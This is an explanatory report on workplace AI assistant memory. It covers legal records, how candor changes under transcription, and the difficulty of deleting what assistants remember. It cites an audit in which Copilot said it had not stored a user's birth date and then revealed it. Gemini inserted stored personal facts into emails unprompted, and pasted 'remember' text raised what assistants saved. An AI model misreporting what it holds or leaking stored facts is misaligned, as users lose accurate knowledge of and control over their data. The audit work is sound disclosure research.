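The engineer's remark may not hurt the heater firm. Suppose the engineer came back to ChatGPT on March 24 with results from a nine-hour test, in which the thermostat had cut the power at the right temperature every time. With both chats, the firm can show that an employee raised a concern and that it tested the part within two weeks. That is a strong answer to a claim that the firm knew of a danger and did nothing.

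If the firm has only the memory summary, its record may mention a thermostat that overheats but not the test. The firm might still have the test report, which it keeps for 15 years under its retention schedule, but the report may not include the reason for the test. A firm that responds to warnings therefore has good reason to keep the full chats, or to put the warning and the response together in the test file.

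If the firm ignored the warning, the chat is as harmful as the firm's lawyers would fear, and ChatGPT's replies can make it worse. ChatGPT may have replied on March 10 that an overheating thermostat can cause burns and fires, and that the firm should test it before selling any heaters. The customer's lawyers could read that reply to a jury, much as the judge in the Krafton case quoted the advice the chief executive had received. If the engineer had raised the worry in a hallway instead, a colleague might have given the same advice, but no one could have quoted the exact words in court.

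## Whether fuller records make organizations more answerable

People who want fuller records expect them to expose wrongdoing and so make managers behave better. Their opponents expect staff to keep risky remarks off the record, leaving long records with little substance. For example, an engineer who hears that a lawyer can read a chat aloud to a jury may not type the next worry. Both sides could be right, so it matters how large each effect is.

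The US Supreme Court accepted both arguments in 1974, when it ruled on President Nixon's White House tapes. The justices agreed that people who expect their remarks to become public "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances", but they still ordered him to hand over the tapes. He resigned just over two weeks later. The tapes are a poor test of candor, though, because most of the people recorded didn't know about the recorders. Nixon knew and incriminated himself anyway. He had presumably stopped thinking about the recorders, since the main ones started automatically when anyone spoke.

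### The Fed's hidden transcripts

The Federal Reserve accidentally provided a better test. Since the 1970s, staff had taped meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, to help write the minutes. Members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed agreed to publish them with a five-year delay and later extended the policy to future meetings.

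Researchers therefore have nearly complete records of the same people talking before and after they learned that outsiders would read their words. Such records are rare because a group that thinks nobody is recording it usually leaves no record.

Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, had told Congress that the committee could not work well if members worried about their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" becoming public. The engineer's remark about the thermostat was such a notion.

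Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested his prediction on the meetings from 1989 to 1997. Greenspan would propose an interest rate, the other members would respond, and then the committee would vote. The data, which Meade (2005) had described, recorded whether each member disagreed with the proposal aloud and how each voting member voted. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree with Greenspan aloud, even after the researchers allowed for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts.

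The votes served as a check because the Fed had always published them. If members were holding back because of the transcripts, they should have changed what they said but not how they voted. Meade and Stasavage found no effect on the votes.

In *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) counted disagreements among voting members in the same data, excluding 1993, and the raw numbers are less clear-cut.

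| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 32 | 32 |
| Opinions given | 325 | 320 |
| Spoken disagreements with Greenspan | 48 | 27 |
| Of these, by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Votes against his proposal | 35 | 13 |
| Of these, by governors | 16 | 2 |

Spoken disagreement fell from about 15% of opinions to 8%, a drop of less than one objection per meeting. Votes against Greenspan fell by even more, although they had been public throughout. So members were probably coming to agree with him for other reasons too, and how much of the drop in spoken disagreement was due to the transcripts depends on how well the controls captured those reasons.

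Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, doubted that publishing the transcripts had done much harm. They pointed out that disagreement with Greenspan was already low and that the committee had gained more moderate members. They counted the sentences containing words associated with reasoning in every transcript from 1978 to 2007. The share rose from 14.3% before the change to 18.6% after it, but most of the rise began when Greenspan became chair in 1987. After controlling for the chair and economic conditions, they found that publication had no significant effect. Members started to speak more formally, using fewer contractions, but that largely wore off.

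This result is compatible with the earlier one, because a member can read out a statement full of reasons and still avoid telling the chair he is wrong.

### Better prepared and less spontaneous

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for both benefits and harm from making members' words public. Someone whose words will become public has a reason to prepare, but also to agree with everyone else. The paper separates the two main parts of each meeting. In the first, members present a view of the economy that they have prepared over several weeks. In the second, they respond to the chair's proposal, which leaves more room for unscripted talk.

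After 1993, the average member used about 30% more words in the policy discussion but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members also cited far more numbers. This suggests that members had begun reading out speeches, but the averages could be misleading. The Fed had started lightly editing its transcripts, which might have removed short interruptions, and the economy had also changed.

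Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans. Outsiders have mostly made up their minds about someone with 20 years at the Fed, so a newcomer has more reputation to win or lose. A recession or a change in editing should affect everyone at a meeting, so comparing the two groups largely removes its effect.

After the change, newcomers cited more data and covered a wider range of subjects in the economic discussion than veterans did. In the policy discussion, a newcomer's statements fell by about a third of the earlier average and questions by about half, compared with a colleague who had 20 more years of experience. Newcomers also became slightly more likely to go along with Greenspan, by 3.5% on a measure that software estimated from the subjects they discussed. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's own coding of dissent instead, the difference between newcomers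 and veterans was in the same direction but not significant.

To compare the gain from preparation with the loss from conformity, Hansen and colleagues borrowed an idea from search engines, which rank a web page by the pages that link to it. A committee member counted as influential if colleagues later took up the same subjects. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan at the following meeting rose by between 2% and 12%, depending on the measure. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain was at least as large as the loss, but said this did not prove that policy improved. One weakness of the measure is that a newcomer who correctly guesses what Greenspan will discuss next looks influential, although such guessing is closer to conformity.

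Some of the debate may have moved to unrecorded meetings. In a mathematical model by Swank and colleagues, committee members want to look competent and so want to hide their disagreements. When somebody transcribes the formal meeting, they settle their differences beforehand. If only some members attend the earlier meeting, the decision can be worse than one made entirely in secret, because it draws on less information.

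Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, described something similar in his memoir. The governors met without the regional presidents on the day before the committee met, and he called those sessions "a serious exchange of ideas", unlike the prepackaged presentations that followed. Meyer joined after 1993, so he could not say whether these talks had been rarer before then. Hansen and colleagues also got stronger results when they left the other governors out of their analysis, so the governors' private meetings don't explain why newcomers went quiet.

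### Answers that arrive late

The transcripts did let the public check the committee's work, but only years later. In February 2014 the Fed released those from 2008, which showed members still worrying about inflation the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, when the committee left interest rates unchanged. Historians learned a great deal, but Ben Bernanke, the chair in 2008, had left the job weeks before the release, so nobody could use the transcripts to question him while he was in office.

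Central bankers still disagree about how to balance full records against candid debate. Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chair in 2026, argued in a 2023 interview for taping only the final round, in which members explain their votes. According to Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate, Warsh says* (2026), he thinks officials on tape "instinctively tend to hedge their bets". The Bank of England adopted a version of his approach after he reviewed its practices in 2014. It doesn't record the first day's debate and publishes a transcript of the second day after eight years.

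Donald Kohn, a former Fed vice chair, told Reuters that publication had impeded discussion "to some extent" but had also made members prepare better. He added that recent chairs also take away spontaneity by hearing members' views privately before the meeting. The political scientist Sarah Binder warned that switching off the recorder would make people suspicious. In June, American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'* reported that Warsh would not say which practices he wanted to change. *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency* (Koroes, 2026) reported that by October Robert Hetzel, a former Richmond Fed official, was asking the Fed to publish its transcripts sooner.

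### Open access and empty archives

Historians have a similar worry about freedom of information laws, which let the public request government documents. If officials expect a journalist to read their memos, they may stop writing candid ones, leaving little of interest for future historians. Flinn and Jones (2009) gave their edited book *Freedom of information* the subtitle "open access, empty archives?"

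Britain's Freedom of Information Act took full effect in 2005. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London interviewed officials and others for *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK* (2010), and found little evidence that the law had made officials less frank or worsened their record keeping. In 2012 several former ministers and senior officials told a House of Commons committee the opposite, but the committee could not conclude with any certainty that the law had caused this chilling effect.

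Neither kind of testimony is very good evidence. Officials who had stopped keeping proper records would be admitting to bad practice by saying so, and some of those who complained about the law wanted Parliament to weaken it. Nobody can count the memos that officials never wrote. The Fed's staff happened to keep a secret archive of how people spoke before the rules changed, but no similar archive exists for British ministries.

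There is better evidence that sensitive talk moves elsewhere. In 2011 the *Financial Times* reported that Michael Gove, then Britain's education secretary, and his advisers had used private email for government business. The regulator decided that freedom of information law covered those messages too. American brokers similarly took client business to WhatsApp. But officials also have a reason to keep records, because having nothing to show an inquiry can be worse than having something embarrassing. Studies so far suggest that freedom of information laws have reduced candor less than ministers feared, but the studies can't rule out a moderate loss.

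### Being watched at work

Ministers and central bankers expect scrutiny, but most employees mainly worry about their boss. Ethan Bernstein studied a huge mobile phone factory in China for *The Transparency Paradox* (2012). The floor was open so that managers could see every production line. Student researchers who worked on the lines found that workers had discovered faster methods and hid them when managers came by. Bernstein then had curtains hung around a few lines, and their output rose by 10% to 15%.

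The curtains hid workers from their managers but not from one another, so people on the same line could still share what they learned. The experiment covered only a few lines in one factory and was more about what people did than what they said. Still, the workers' situation is probably closer to the engineer's than the Fed's is, because the engineer was also trying something before being sure it was right.

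Aviation shows that people will write down mistakes if they trust the reader. Since 1976 pilots and air traffic controllers have sent reports of errors and near misses to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's license, generally agrees not to use these reports to punish people. The program has collected well over a million reports. Filing one can also spare a pilot some penalties, which gives pilots an incentive that an engineer typing to an assistant lacks.

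### What carries over to AI memory

It is hard to find direct studies of how staff write to an assistant when they know their employer can read the chats. Indirect evidence suggests that many users don't yet expect anyone to read what they write. Most of the ChatGPT users Chen and colleagues interviewed were surprised by what it remembered. Krafton's chief executive asked ChatGPT for advice that a judge later quoted.

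People may also be more open with software than with a person. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had a virtual interviewer on a screen ask people about their health. Those who believed software controlled the interviewer were less afraid to reveal things about themselves than those who believed a person did. At work, a computer answers an employee, but the firm can read the conversation afterwards.

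Staff today therefore resemble the Fed's members before October 1993, who talked freely because they thought nobody kept the tapes. The members' reaction to learning otherwise is the part of the Fed research that carries over best. If a firm disciplined someone over an old chat and the news got around, its staff would probably react similarly. They would raise fewer doubts in the chat and more in the hallway, and the newest employees, who have the least reputation to fall back on, would probably hold back most.

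The benefit of the Fed's transcripts carries over less well to chats with an assistant. Fed members became better prepared mostly for the part of the meeting that they could plan in advance. A chat is more like the other part, where newcomers became quieter, because people use chats to work out what they think. An engineer who researched the thermostat thoroughly before mentioning it to ChatGPT would get less help from ChatGPT and might never mention it. So recording these chats could do most of the harm of the Fed's transcripts and bring little of the benefit. The harm may also be smaller, though, because the engineer has no chairman like Greenspan in the room to agree with.

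Another difference is that the Fed releases its transcripts after five years, while an employer can read a chat the same afternoon, before the engineer's next pay review. The Fed studies may therefore understate how much recording would silence people at work.

AI memory also differs from a transcript in how it is created. A Fed member knows when a meeting starts and can choose what to say in it. The engineer mentioned the thermostat while asking about something else, and a background process may have saved the remark. Fed members who hold back because of a transcript can at least check it for accuracy, whereas the engineer may never see the line in the memory summary that changes "may overheat" to "overheats".

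A workplace AI memory also has different readers from the Fed's transcripts, which let the public judge powerful officials. It mostly lets an employer judge its staff, and the public sees it only through a lawsuit or, for some public bodies, a records request. Unless the warning reaches someone outside the engineer's account, a fuller record makes the engineer more answerable to the firm, but not the firm more answerable to its customers.

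### Who learns about the thermostat

OpenAI gives Enterprise customers tools to export their employees' chats, so the heater firm can read the engineer's remark if it looks for it. The engineer's colleagues probably can't. Other arrangements are possible. The table assumes that the firm still has the chat and that the customer's lawyer writes on August 17, 2026. The last column is a guess based on the studies above.

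| Who can read the chat or memory | Who learns of the warning | Effect on what the engineer types |
|---|---|---|
| Only the engineer | Nobody else, unless a lawsuit forces it out | Little |
| The engineer, and compliance staff who have a reason to look | Compliance staff, probably after August 17 | Little, until staff hear about a search |
| The engineer and their manager, at any time | The manager, perhaps in March | Large, especially for a new employee |
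| Everyone working on the heater, through a shared memory | The person signing off the product, if the assistant brings it up | Moderate |
| Anyone, after five years | The public, in March 2031 | Moderate, if the Fed is a guide |

The second row is closest to what the firm has now. This arrangement protects the engineer's candor fairly well, but the firm is likely to find the warning only after someone has been burned. The firm could then say that nobody in charge knew, although American courts often treat what an employee learns on the job as known to the employer.

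Letting the manager read everything might get the thermostat tested in time. But a manager who is behind schedule could read the warning and do nothing, and unless the firm logs who opened the chat, nobody could later prove the manager had read it. Bernstein's factory suggests that the engineer would also learn to raise such doubts where the manager couldn't see them, which would spare the firm embarrassment but leave it without the written warning.

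A shared memory gives the warning the best chance of reaching the person who can act on it. Removing the engineer's name from the warning, as NASA does with pilots' reports, would protect the engineer less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots could have written any given report, but the heater firm may have only one or two people who work on thermostats.

Publishing records after five years protects candid discussion of interest rates, but the same delay would leave a dangerous heater in people's homes. Only this last rule would let the burned customer see the chat without a lawsuit, and by then the burn would be more than four years old.

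## Whether an AI memory can be made to forget

Every rule about who may read an AI memory, and for how long, assumes that a firm can delete things from it. A user can delete a chat in a couple of clicks, but deleting a fact is harder because the assistant may already have copied it to several other places, some of which the user can't see.

### One deletion request

In April 2026 the heater firm's manager asked ChatGPT to reword a message arranging cover for a colleague who was off with depression. Suppose the colleague comes back in June, hears about the message and asks the manager to get rid of it, and the manager deletes the chat.

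That may not be enough, because a saved memory can outlast its chat. According to OpenAI's help page on memory as of October 2026, the manager has to delete the saved memory, the chat where the fact first came up and every other source that mentions it to remove the fact completely. Those sources include the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. If the manager sent the message by email and has connected that account, ChatGPT can still read about the depression there.

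Some menu options do less than a user might expect. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up, but deletes nothing. "Delete and turn off memory" clears what the summary shows but keeps the old chats. If the manager later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may recreate the same memory from those chats.

| Where the fact may be | What removes it | How it can survive or return |
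|---|---|---|
| Chat log | Deleting the chat | A later chat may repeat the fact |
| Saved memory | Deleting the entry | Old chats still mention it |
| Memory summary | Deleting the item from the summary | The system may write it again from a chat, file or email that is still there |
| Search index | Nothing the user controls | An entry can outlast the chat if the two fall out of step |
| Backups | Nothing the user controls | Restoring an old backup brings the fact back unless someone repeats the deletion |
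| Safety and debugging logs | Time | OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days |

OpenAI's help page does not mention search indexes or backups, so those two rows describe how online services generally work. The page says that deletions can take time to spread through the system. It also says that turning memory off doesn't stop "limited safety and security uses" of a user's context in rare, high-risk situations, and it gives no time limit for those uses. A manager who completed every deletion step on June 1 might have to wait until July for the last copy to be deleted, and could not confirm that it had been.

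### Why fading is not deleting

Some memory systems forget by decay, which means they lower the rank of memories that nobody has used for a while. The idea comes from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's work on how people forget. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on AI agents that keep information between sessions, found that decay was the most common way of handling forgetting. The survey also points out that decay can't satisfy a deletion request, because the memory is still there and the right question will bring it up.

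Suppose a system scores each memory by its relevance to the question, halves the score for every month since anyone used it, and shows the model the top five. After six months without use, the note about the colleague's depression keeps 1/64 of its score. If the manager asks who should lead a new project, dozens of more recently used notes will outrank it. But if the manager asks who was off sick in the spring, nothing else in the store is relevant, so the note still ranks first.

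Decay would therefore prevent much of the everyday harm, since the assistant would rarely raise the illness unprompted, but it wouldn't help a firm that had told the colleague the note was gone.

Fully deleting a fact requires removing every copy derived from it, which the survey by Ding and colleagues calls deletion propagation. The survey lists where a fact may have spread, including raw logs, summaries, caches of earlier prompts, memories shared between agents, and procedures that an agent has learned on its own. The fact may also be in embeddings, the lists of numbers that a search system uses to find text with a similar meaning. The survey reports research in which supposedly forgotten information came back when someone asked for it indirectly or under another name.

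To propagate a deletion, the system needs a record of which items came from which. One method in the survey withdraws everything derived from the deleted source, then restores only what the system can rebuild from the remaining sources. In the manager's case, the system would stop using the memory summary until it had rewritten it without the April chat. The method fails if the system condensed hundreds of chats into a few paragraphs without recording which chat supplied which line. It would also have failed for ChatGPT's original saved memories, which had no link to their source chats.

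Researchers have paid much less attention to making AI memory forget than to making it work. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 deal with retrieving memories, 66 with forgetting them and 27 with undoing the effects of a bad one. The counts depend on how the papers were sorted, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

### An audit of five assistants

In *ForgetMeNot*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested whether deletion works in products people use. In June and July 2026 they audited free accounts on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and Replika, a companion app. They invented two people and gave each 83 personal facts, ranging from a favorite food to a passport number and an eating disorder. They chose unusual details that an assistant could not easily guess.

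The invented user gave the assistants these facts in two ways. In ordinary chats, the user mentioned them while asking for help with tasks such as budgeting or writing an email, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. In the other version, the user pasted in a document or email that happened to contain words like "remember" and asked for a summary or rewrite.

The researchers then questioned each assistant with everything intact, again after deleting the chats, and again after deleting both the chats and the stored memories. Some questions were direct ("Do you remember my...? If yes, tell me exactly"). Others involved a task that required the fact, or were presented as urgent. The audit took about 3,800 sessions, 636 to plant the facts and the rest to ask about them. An AI model marked the answers, and its marks matched those of human markers on 99% of a sample of 500.

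The table's first two columns of figures show the share of the 83 facts that turned up at least once after ordinary chats. The other columns show the share of direct questions the assistant answered correctly.

| Assistant | Facts stored | Facts the user could see | Correct answers, chats deleted | Correct answers, chats and memories deleted | The same, after pasted "remember" text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
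| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 35% | 27% | 28% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 26% | 13% | 18% |
| Copilot | 40% | 0% | 25% | 24% | 2% |
| Gemini | 34% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 8% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 10% | 1% | 5% |

All five assistants disclosed some facts after the researchers had deleted everything they could, though Claude disclosed the least. After ordinary chats, Gemini answered no direct questions but still gave the fact in response to about 3% of indirect ones. ChatGPT's disclosures included a history of ulcerative colitis, drug use and experiences of harassment.

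Deleting stored memories as well as chats nearly emptied Claude's memory but had much less effect on ChatGPT's. Deleting Copilot's memories changed almost nothing after ordinary chats, but cut correct answers from 33% to 2% after the pasted text. The delete buttons were the same both times and the test used only two invented people, so some of this difference may be chance.

The audit may also overstate how much the companies keep for good. The researchers waited 48 hours after deleting, while OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to remove what it has learned from past chats. They cleared ChatGPT's chats and saved memories but don't mention the memory summary, which OpenAI treats as a separate place to delete from. They also had no accounts that had never been told the facts, so nobody knows how many answers were lucky guesses. Asking for the date of someone's surgery also tells the assistant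 that there was one. (Gemini's option to delete all memories was missing, so the researchers cleared its activity history instead.)

The audit is good evidence that ordinary users can't count on the delete buttons to remove a fact within two days. It can't show whether the fact is still there after two months, or whether business accounts behave the same way. To find out, the heater firm would need to repeat the test on its own account and wait longer.

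After ordinary chats, direct questions drew out an average of 42% of the 83 facts, while the memory pages that users can open showed 21%. The paper describes this gap between what assistants store and what users can see as "around 20%", meaning percentage points. Users could see about half as many facts as direct questions drew out, and an even smaller share of all the facts that turned up by any route. The gap varied widely between assistants. Claude's page showed as many facts as direct questions drew out, while Gemini's and Copilot's showed none.

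This gap makes deletion harder, because people can't remove an entry they don't know about. Asking the assistant what it has stored is not a reliable check either. In one of the paper's examples, Copilot responded that it had not stored the user's birth date, but then gave the date in reply to a less direct question.

Office workers often paste other people's emails into AI assistants, and the word "remember" in pasted text raised the share of facts Copilot stored from 40% to 65%. If a supplier's email says "please remember that our contact is on sick leave", an assistant could save that although nobody at the firm asked it to. When Gemini sent emails for the invented users, in 32% of tests it included stored facts that nobody had mentioned in that conversation. Over the whole experiment, it sent out 59 of the 83 stored facts at least once. Those emails are derived copies, which the assistant's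 memory settings cannot delete.

### Compared with a memory that never held the fact

An assistant that says it doesn't remember something may have lost the information, or may only be declining to repeat it. The best way to tell is to compare it with an assistant that never had the information. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) makes this comparison using Gemma 3, a small open model from Google.

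Ramesh worked on a different kind of memory from ChatGPT's notes. As a model reads a conversation, it computes a set of numbers for each token and uses them to write a reply. People can't read these numbers, and the later ones depend partly on the earlier ones. Ramesh altered the model so that it recorded which numbers came from which exchange. To delete an exchange, the system excluded its numbers and rebalanced the rest. Ramesh compared the result with the same model rereading the whole conversation without that exchange.

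In one test conversation, a user reported a mortgage pre-approval of $350,000 and later updated it to $400,000. Ramesh deleted the update. A model that was only told to forget the update still answered $400,000. A model using the edited memory answered $350,000, as did one that reread the conversation without the update.

The same pattern held across 96 test conversations. The model disclosed the deleted answer in 54 of them when it was only told to forget, in 15 after the edit, and in 13 after rereading the conversation without the exchange. Because a model can sometimes get the answer from the rest of the conversation or from general knowledge, as in those 13 cases, not all 15 disclosures after the edit can be counted as failures to delete.

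Repeated questioning gave a similar result. On a separate set of records, Ramesh asked 18 questions 200 times each. The model that had been told to forget gave the exact answer to every question at least once. After the edit, it did so for three questions, the same three it could answer without ever having had the record.

The edit still left traces. Ramesh tried to distinguish edited memories from ones that had never held the record, using the probability the model assigned to each word of the answer. Given one memory of each kind, this attack would identify the edited one about two times in three for a typical record, compared with half the time by guessing. In an earlier pilot, the edit had made the deleted answer less likely than if the user had never mentioned it. Someone could therefore look for deleted secrets by searching for answers with unusually low probabilities.

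For most firms this trace hardly matters, since using it requires close access to the model. The timings are more useful. The edit took about 25 seconds, while an unaltered model could reread the short test conversation without the deleted exchange in 0.7 seconds. The edit was an early version that did unnecessary work, and longer conversations take longer to reread, but rereading was simpler and more thorough.

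The same method would work for a memory summary if the firm still had the chats behind it. The firm could delete the April chat, discard the summary and have the system write a new one from the remaining chats. But at a firm that deletes its logs after 90 days, most of what is in the summary has no surviving source, so rebuilding it would lose nearly everything. The firm would have to edit the summary by hand and hope that no other line depended on the deleted fact.

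Ramesh also notes that if a later message repeats the fact, the system reads it again during rebuilding and puts it back. The manager would therefore need to find every chat that mentioned the colleague's illness, including any in which ChatGPT brought it up.

### Deleted on screen, still in the phone

A memory that the assistant can no longer use may remain on the hardware. *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, by Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues, examines what an investigator could recover after a suspect deleted a conversation in an Android app that runs a language model entirely on the phone. People choose these apps for privacy because no company receives the chats.

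The first app examined, IRIS, left no trace of a deleted chat in the phone's storage. But the phone's working memory still held the text in coded form, along with the numbers the model had computed from it. The app had only stopped pointing to this data, which stayed in memory until something overwrote it.

The researchers then built a tool to collect this material and load it into a fresh copy of the model, so that an investigator could question that copy about the deleted chat. They tested the tool on ten apps in 60 combinations of app, model and settings. The tool recovered everything the model could still use when the user deleted the chat, and about a third of the older material the model had already dropped.

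The method works only if the app is still running when the investigator gets the phone, and restarting the phone would normally clear its working memory. The study also doesn't cover assistants such as ChatGPT, which run on their providers' servers. Because deleted chats can sometimes be recovered this way, the delete button in a private app on an employee's phone does not meet the ISO standard for destroying records, which requires that they be impossible to reconstruct. If lawyers act quickly, they may be able to recover a chat that someone deleted to hide it.

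### When the employer keeps what the employee deletes

Many employers worry more about losing an AI's memories than about failing to delete them. Firms that use Microsoft's Copilot manage its data with Purview, a set of tools for retention, legal holds and searches. Until recently, Purview could search Copilot's memories but could not preserve them, although it could preserve chats.

Copilot stores each memory as a kind of contact card in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. In May 2026, Microsoft employee davidrobbins (2026) told legal teams in *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* that retention policies and legal holds did not apply to these cards. A memory stayed until the user or an administrator deleted it, and deleting a chat did not delete a memory made from it. An employee could therefore permanently delete a memory even while the company had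 their mailbox on hold. Purview's audit log would not have recovered a lost chat either, because it records who used Copilot and when, but not what they typed.

Microsoft's *Retention for Copilot Memory* (2026), a roadmap entry from August, announced a feature that would preserve old versions of memories for "security, compliance, and investigation scenarios". The feature was available by October 4, according to *Microsoft Purview Retention Policies for Copilot Memory* (Asböck, 2026). An administrator can now have Purview keep the earlier version for a set period whenever a user edits or deletes a memory. Purview stores it in a folder that is hidden from the user but that authorized staff can search.

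This partly solves the problem of putting a changing memory on legal hold. If the heater firm used Copilot, and the engineer edited "thermostat may overheat" to "thermostat fixed" in October, the firm could still show a court the earlier wording. But Asböck describes versions that the software saves when a user makes a change. A firm should test whether the software also saves a version when Copilot rewrites a memory by itself, and whether a legal hold on one employee now also covers memories.

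The new setting also means that when an employee deletes a memory about their own depression, Copilot can no longer use it, but the employer still has it and the employee may not know. Keeping deleted memories is easier to justify than H&M's secret notes on staff illnesses, but a firm would be wise to tell its staff about it and to keep the retention period short.

Purview can also delete chats. In February, Microsoft's *Separate Retention policies for Copilots and AI Apps* (2026) announced separate retention periods for Copilot chats and for chats with other AI apps, partly so that customers could delete them sooner. When a chat expires, Microsoft moves it to another hidden folder for at least a day before permanently deleting it. The process that does this runs every one to seven days, so a chat can outlast its retention period by about two weeks.

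Administrators with a special role can remove particular chats sooner, but Microsoft's *Investigate and delete Copilot activity with eDiscovery* lists a deletion limit of ten items per mailbox. That is enough to remove a leaked password, but erasing three years of chats for an employee who wants them gone would be slow.

### Erasing and keeping at the same time

A firm has to be able both to keep and to delete what its AI remembers, sometimes the same sentence. Suppose the manager deleted nothing in June, and the colleague with depression works at the firm's European branch and runs its test lab. The engineer's thermostat retest, due on April 30, never happened because the lab had nobody to run it. On August 17 the burned customer's lawyer writes to the firm, and on September 3 the colleague asks the firm, under the European right to erasure, to delete everything about the illness.

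The message arranging cover now helps explain why the firm missed a safety test, so the firm must preserve it as evidence, but the colleague wants it deleted. European law lets the firm keep what it needs for a legal claim, but not the copy in the manager's memory summary, which could influence who gets the next project.

Software that can only hold or delete a whole account can't handle this case. If the firm freezes the manager's account, the assistant goes on using the information about the illness. If the firm erases every mention of it, it destroys evidence. The system needs a third state between live and deleted, where only the firm's lawyers can open an item and the assistant can't retrieve it. Purview's hidden folder comes close. But as Asböck describes it, the policy saves old versions for a set period whether or not anyone needs them, so it would keep the note about the depression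 even if there were no lawsuit.

The firm also has to give the colleague, or a data protection regulator, evidence that it erased the information, and give the judge evidence that it kept the information unaltered. A single log could serve both purposes. The entries below are invented.

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| August 18, 2026 | Hold 14 opened for chats and memories about the heater. Dated copies made of 212 chats and the manager's memory summary, each with a fingerprint |
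| September 3 | Erasure request 31 received. Search finds one chat, one saved memory, one summary line and one index entry |
| September 4 | Chat falls under hold 14 and moves to the restricted store. Saved memory, summary line and index entry deleted. Same line removed from the held copy of the summary, after lawyers confirm that the chat contains it in full |
| September 5 | Summary rewritten from the remaining chats. Twenty test questions, half of them indirect, get the same answers as from an account that never held the information |
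| October 4 | Provider's 30-day limit on deletion logs ends |
| June 12, 2028 | Hold 14 released. Restricted chat deleted and request 31 closed |

A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the code, so a judge can check that the chat in the restricted store is the one the firm copied in August. The firm shouldn't use fingerprints for items it erases, because common diagnoses are few enough that anyone with the log could compute the code for each one until they found a match. An arbitrary number is safer.

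The log should record what happened to each item without repeating its content. Ding and colleagues describe memory systems that keep a permanent history nobody can alter, which is excellent for audits but makes erasure impossible if the history includes the content. A permanent log of events avoids this conflict as long as its entries don't reveal what was deleted, as "deleted note about depression" would.

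A lawyer would worry about the September 4 entry, because editing a preserved copy looks bad even when the reason is good. A cautious firm would leave the August copy unedited, lock it away with the chat and delete both in 2028. The colleague would have to wait longer, but the firm's actions would be easier to explain to the judge.

The log can show that the firm followed its steps, but it can't rule out other copies. The survey cites research in which a dishonest provider secretly kept data and still passed a test of whether it had deleted it. The heater firm has no particular reason to suspect OpenAI of that, but it can't inspect OpenAI's backups or search indexes. It would need a contract clause stating how long OpenAI keeps each kind of copy, and a written confirmation after each erasure that it could add to the log.

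## What an assistant at work should keep by default

The heater firm's chats expire after 180 days only because somebody in charge of its ChatGPT account picked that number from a menu. If nobody had, the chats would have been kept indefinitely. What a typical firm keeps therefore depends heavily on how often people change a vendor's default.

### How firmly defaults stick

For *Privacy Perceptions and Behaviors of Google Personal Account Holders in Saudi Arabia* (2023), Alashwali and Cranor interviewed 30 people and had them open their own account settings. Google saves searches and app use by default, and 28 of the 30 had left that on. Location history is off by default, and 20 had left it off. The other ten had turned it on, perhaps because an app asked them to.

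People who kept a setting didn't necessarily like it. Google kept searches and app use for 18 months by default. Of 29 people, 21 called this unsuitable, and most proposed something shorter. Of the 18 who had never used the controls, four didn't know about them and seven found the existing settings convenient. One was afraid that changing anything might break their email.

Of the 28 people interviewed, 22 had automatic deletion off. Google had made deletion after 18 months the default more than a year earlier, but only for new accounts, according to 9to5Google's *Google defaults to auto-deleting Web & App Activity, YouTube, Location History* (2020). Most of their accounts were older than the change, so they had probably kept the default they started with. A vendor that shortens its default for new customers may not change anything for existing ones.

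Thirty volunteers, nearly all from one region, can't give precise rates, but other research has found similar behavior. Alashwali (2026), in *Users' Activity Logs*, cites a survey of people with smart speakers. Of those who knew they could delete the speakers' recordings of what they said, 67.9% had never done so. Website owners, many of them businesses, also tend to keep default settings. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) studies sites that opt out of AI training on their content, and attributes 15% to 78% of these opt-outs to vendors' defaults. Few owners used the optional controls.

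The best workplace evidence comes from Google's staff, who could stop their chats from disappearing by turning history on. In the Epic Games case, according to Sidley, about 360 employees under a legal hold each decided whether to turn it on. In the search case, the Justice Department told the court that few, if any, of the employees whose files mattered had changed the setting.

Some of Google's staff had another reason to leave history off, because they knew that a court could read saved chats. 404 Media quotes an exchange in which one employee wanted to keep history on "for memory purposes" and a colleague refused, preferring the default. But some also took the default for an instruction. According to a Justice Department court exhibit, Pandu Nayak, a vice president of search, testified that he had asked colleagues to turn history off because he understood that to be company policy. An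 employer's default may therefore have more influence than a consumer app's.

### What the main assistants keep

The table shows the default settings for firms in early December 2026. They come mainly from the vendors' help pages, including OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise*; Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*; Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off* and *Manage Gemini in Workspace conversation history settings*; and Microsoft's Copilot documentation. A dash means those pages give no default.

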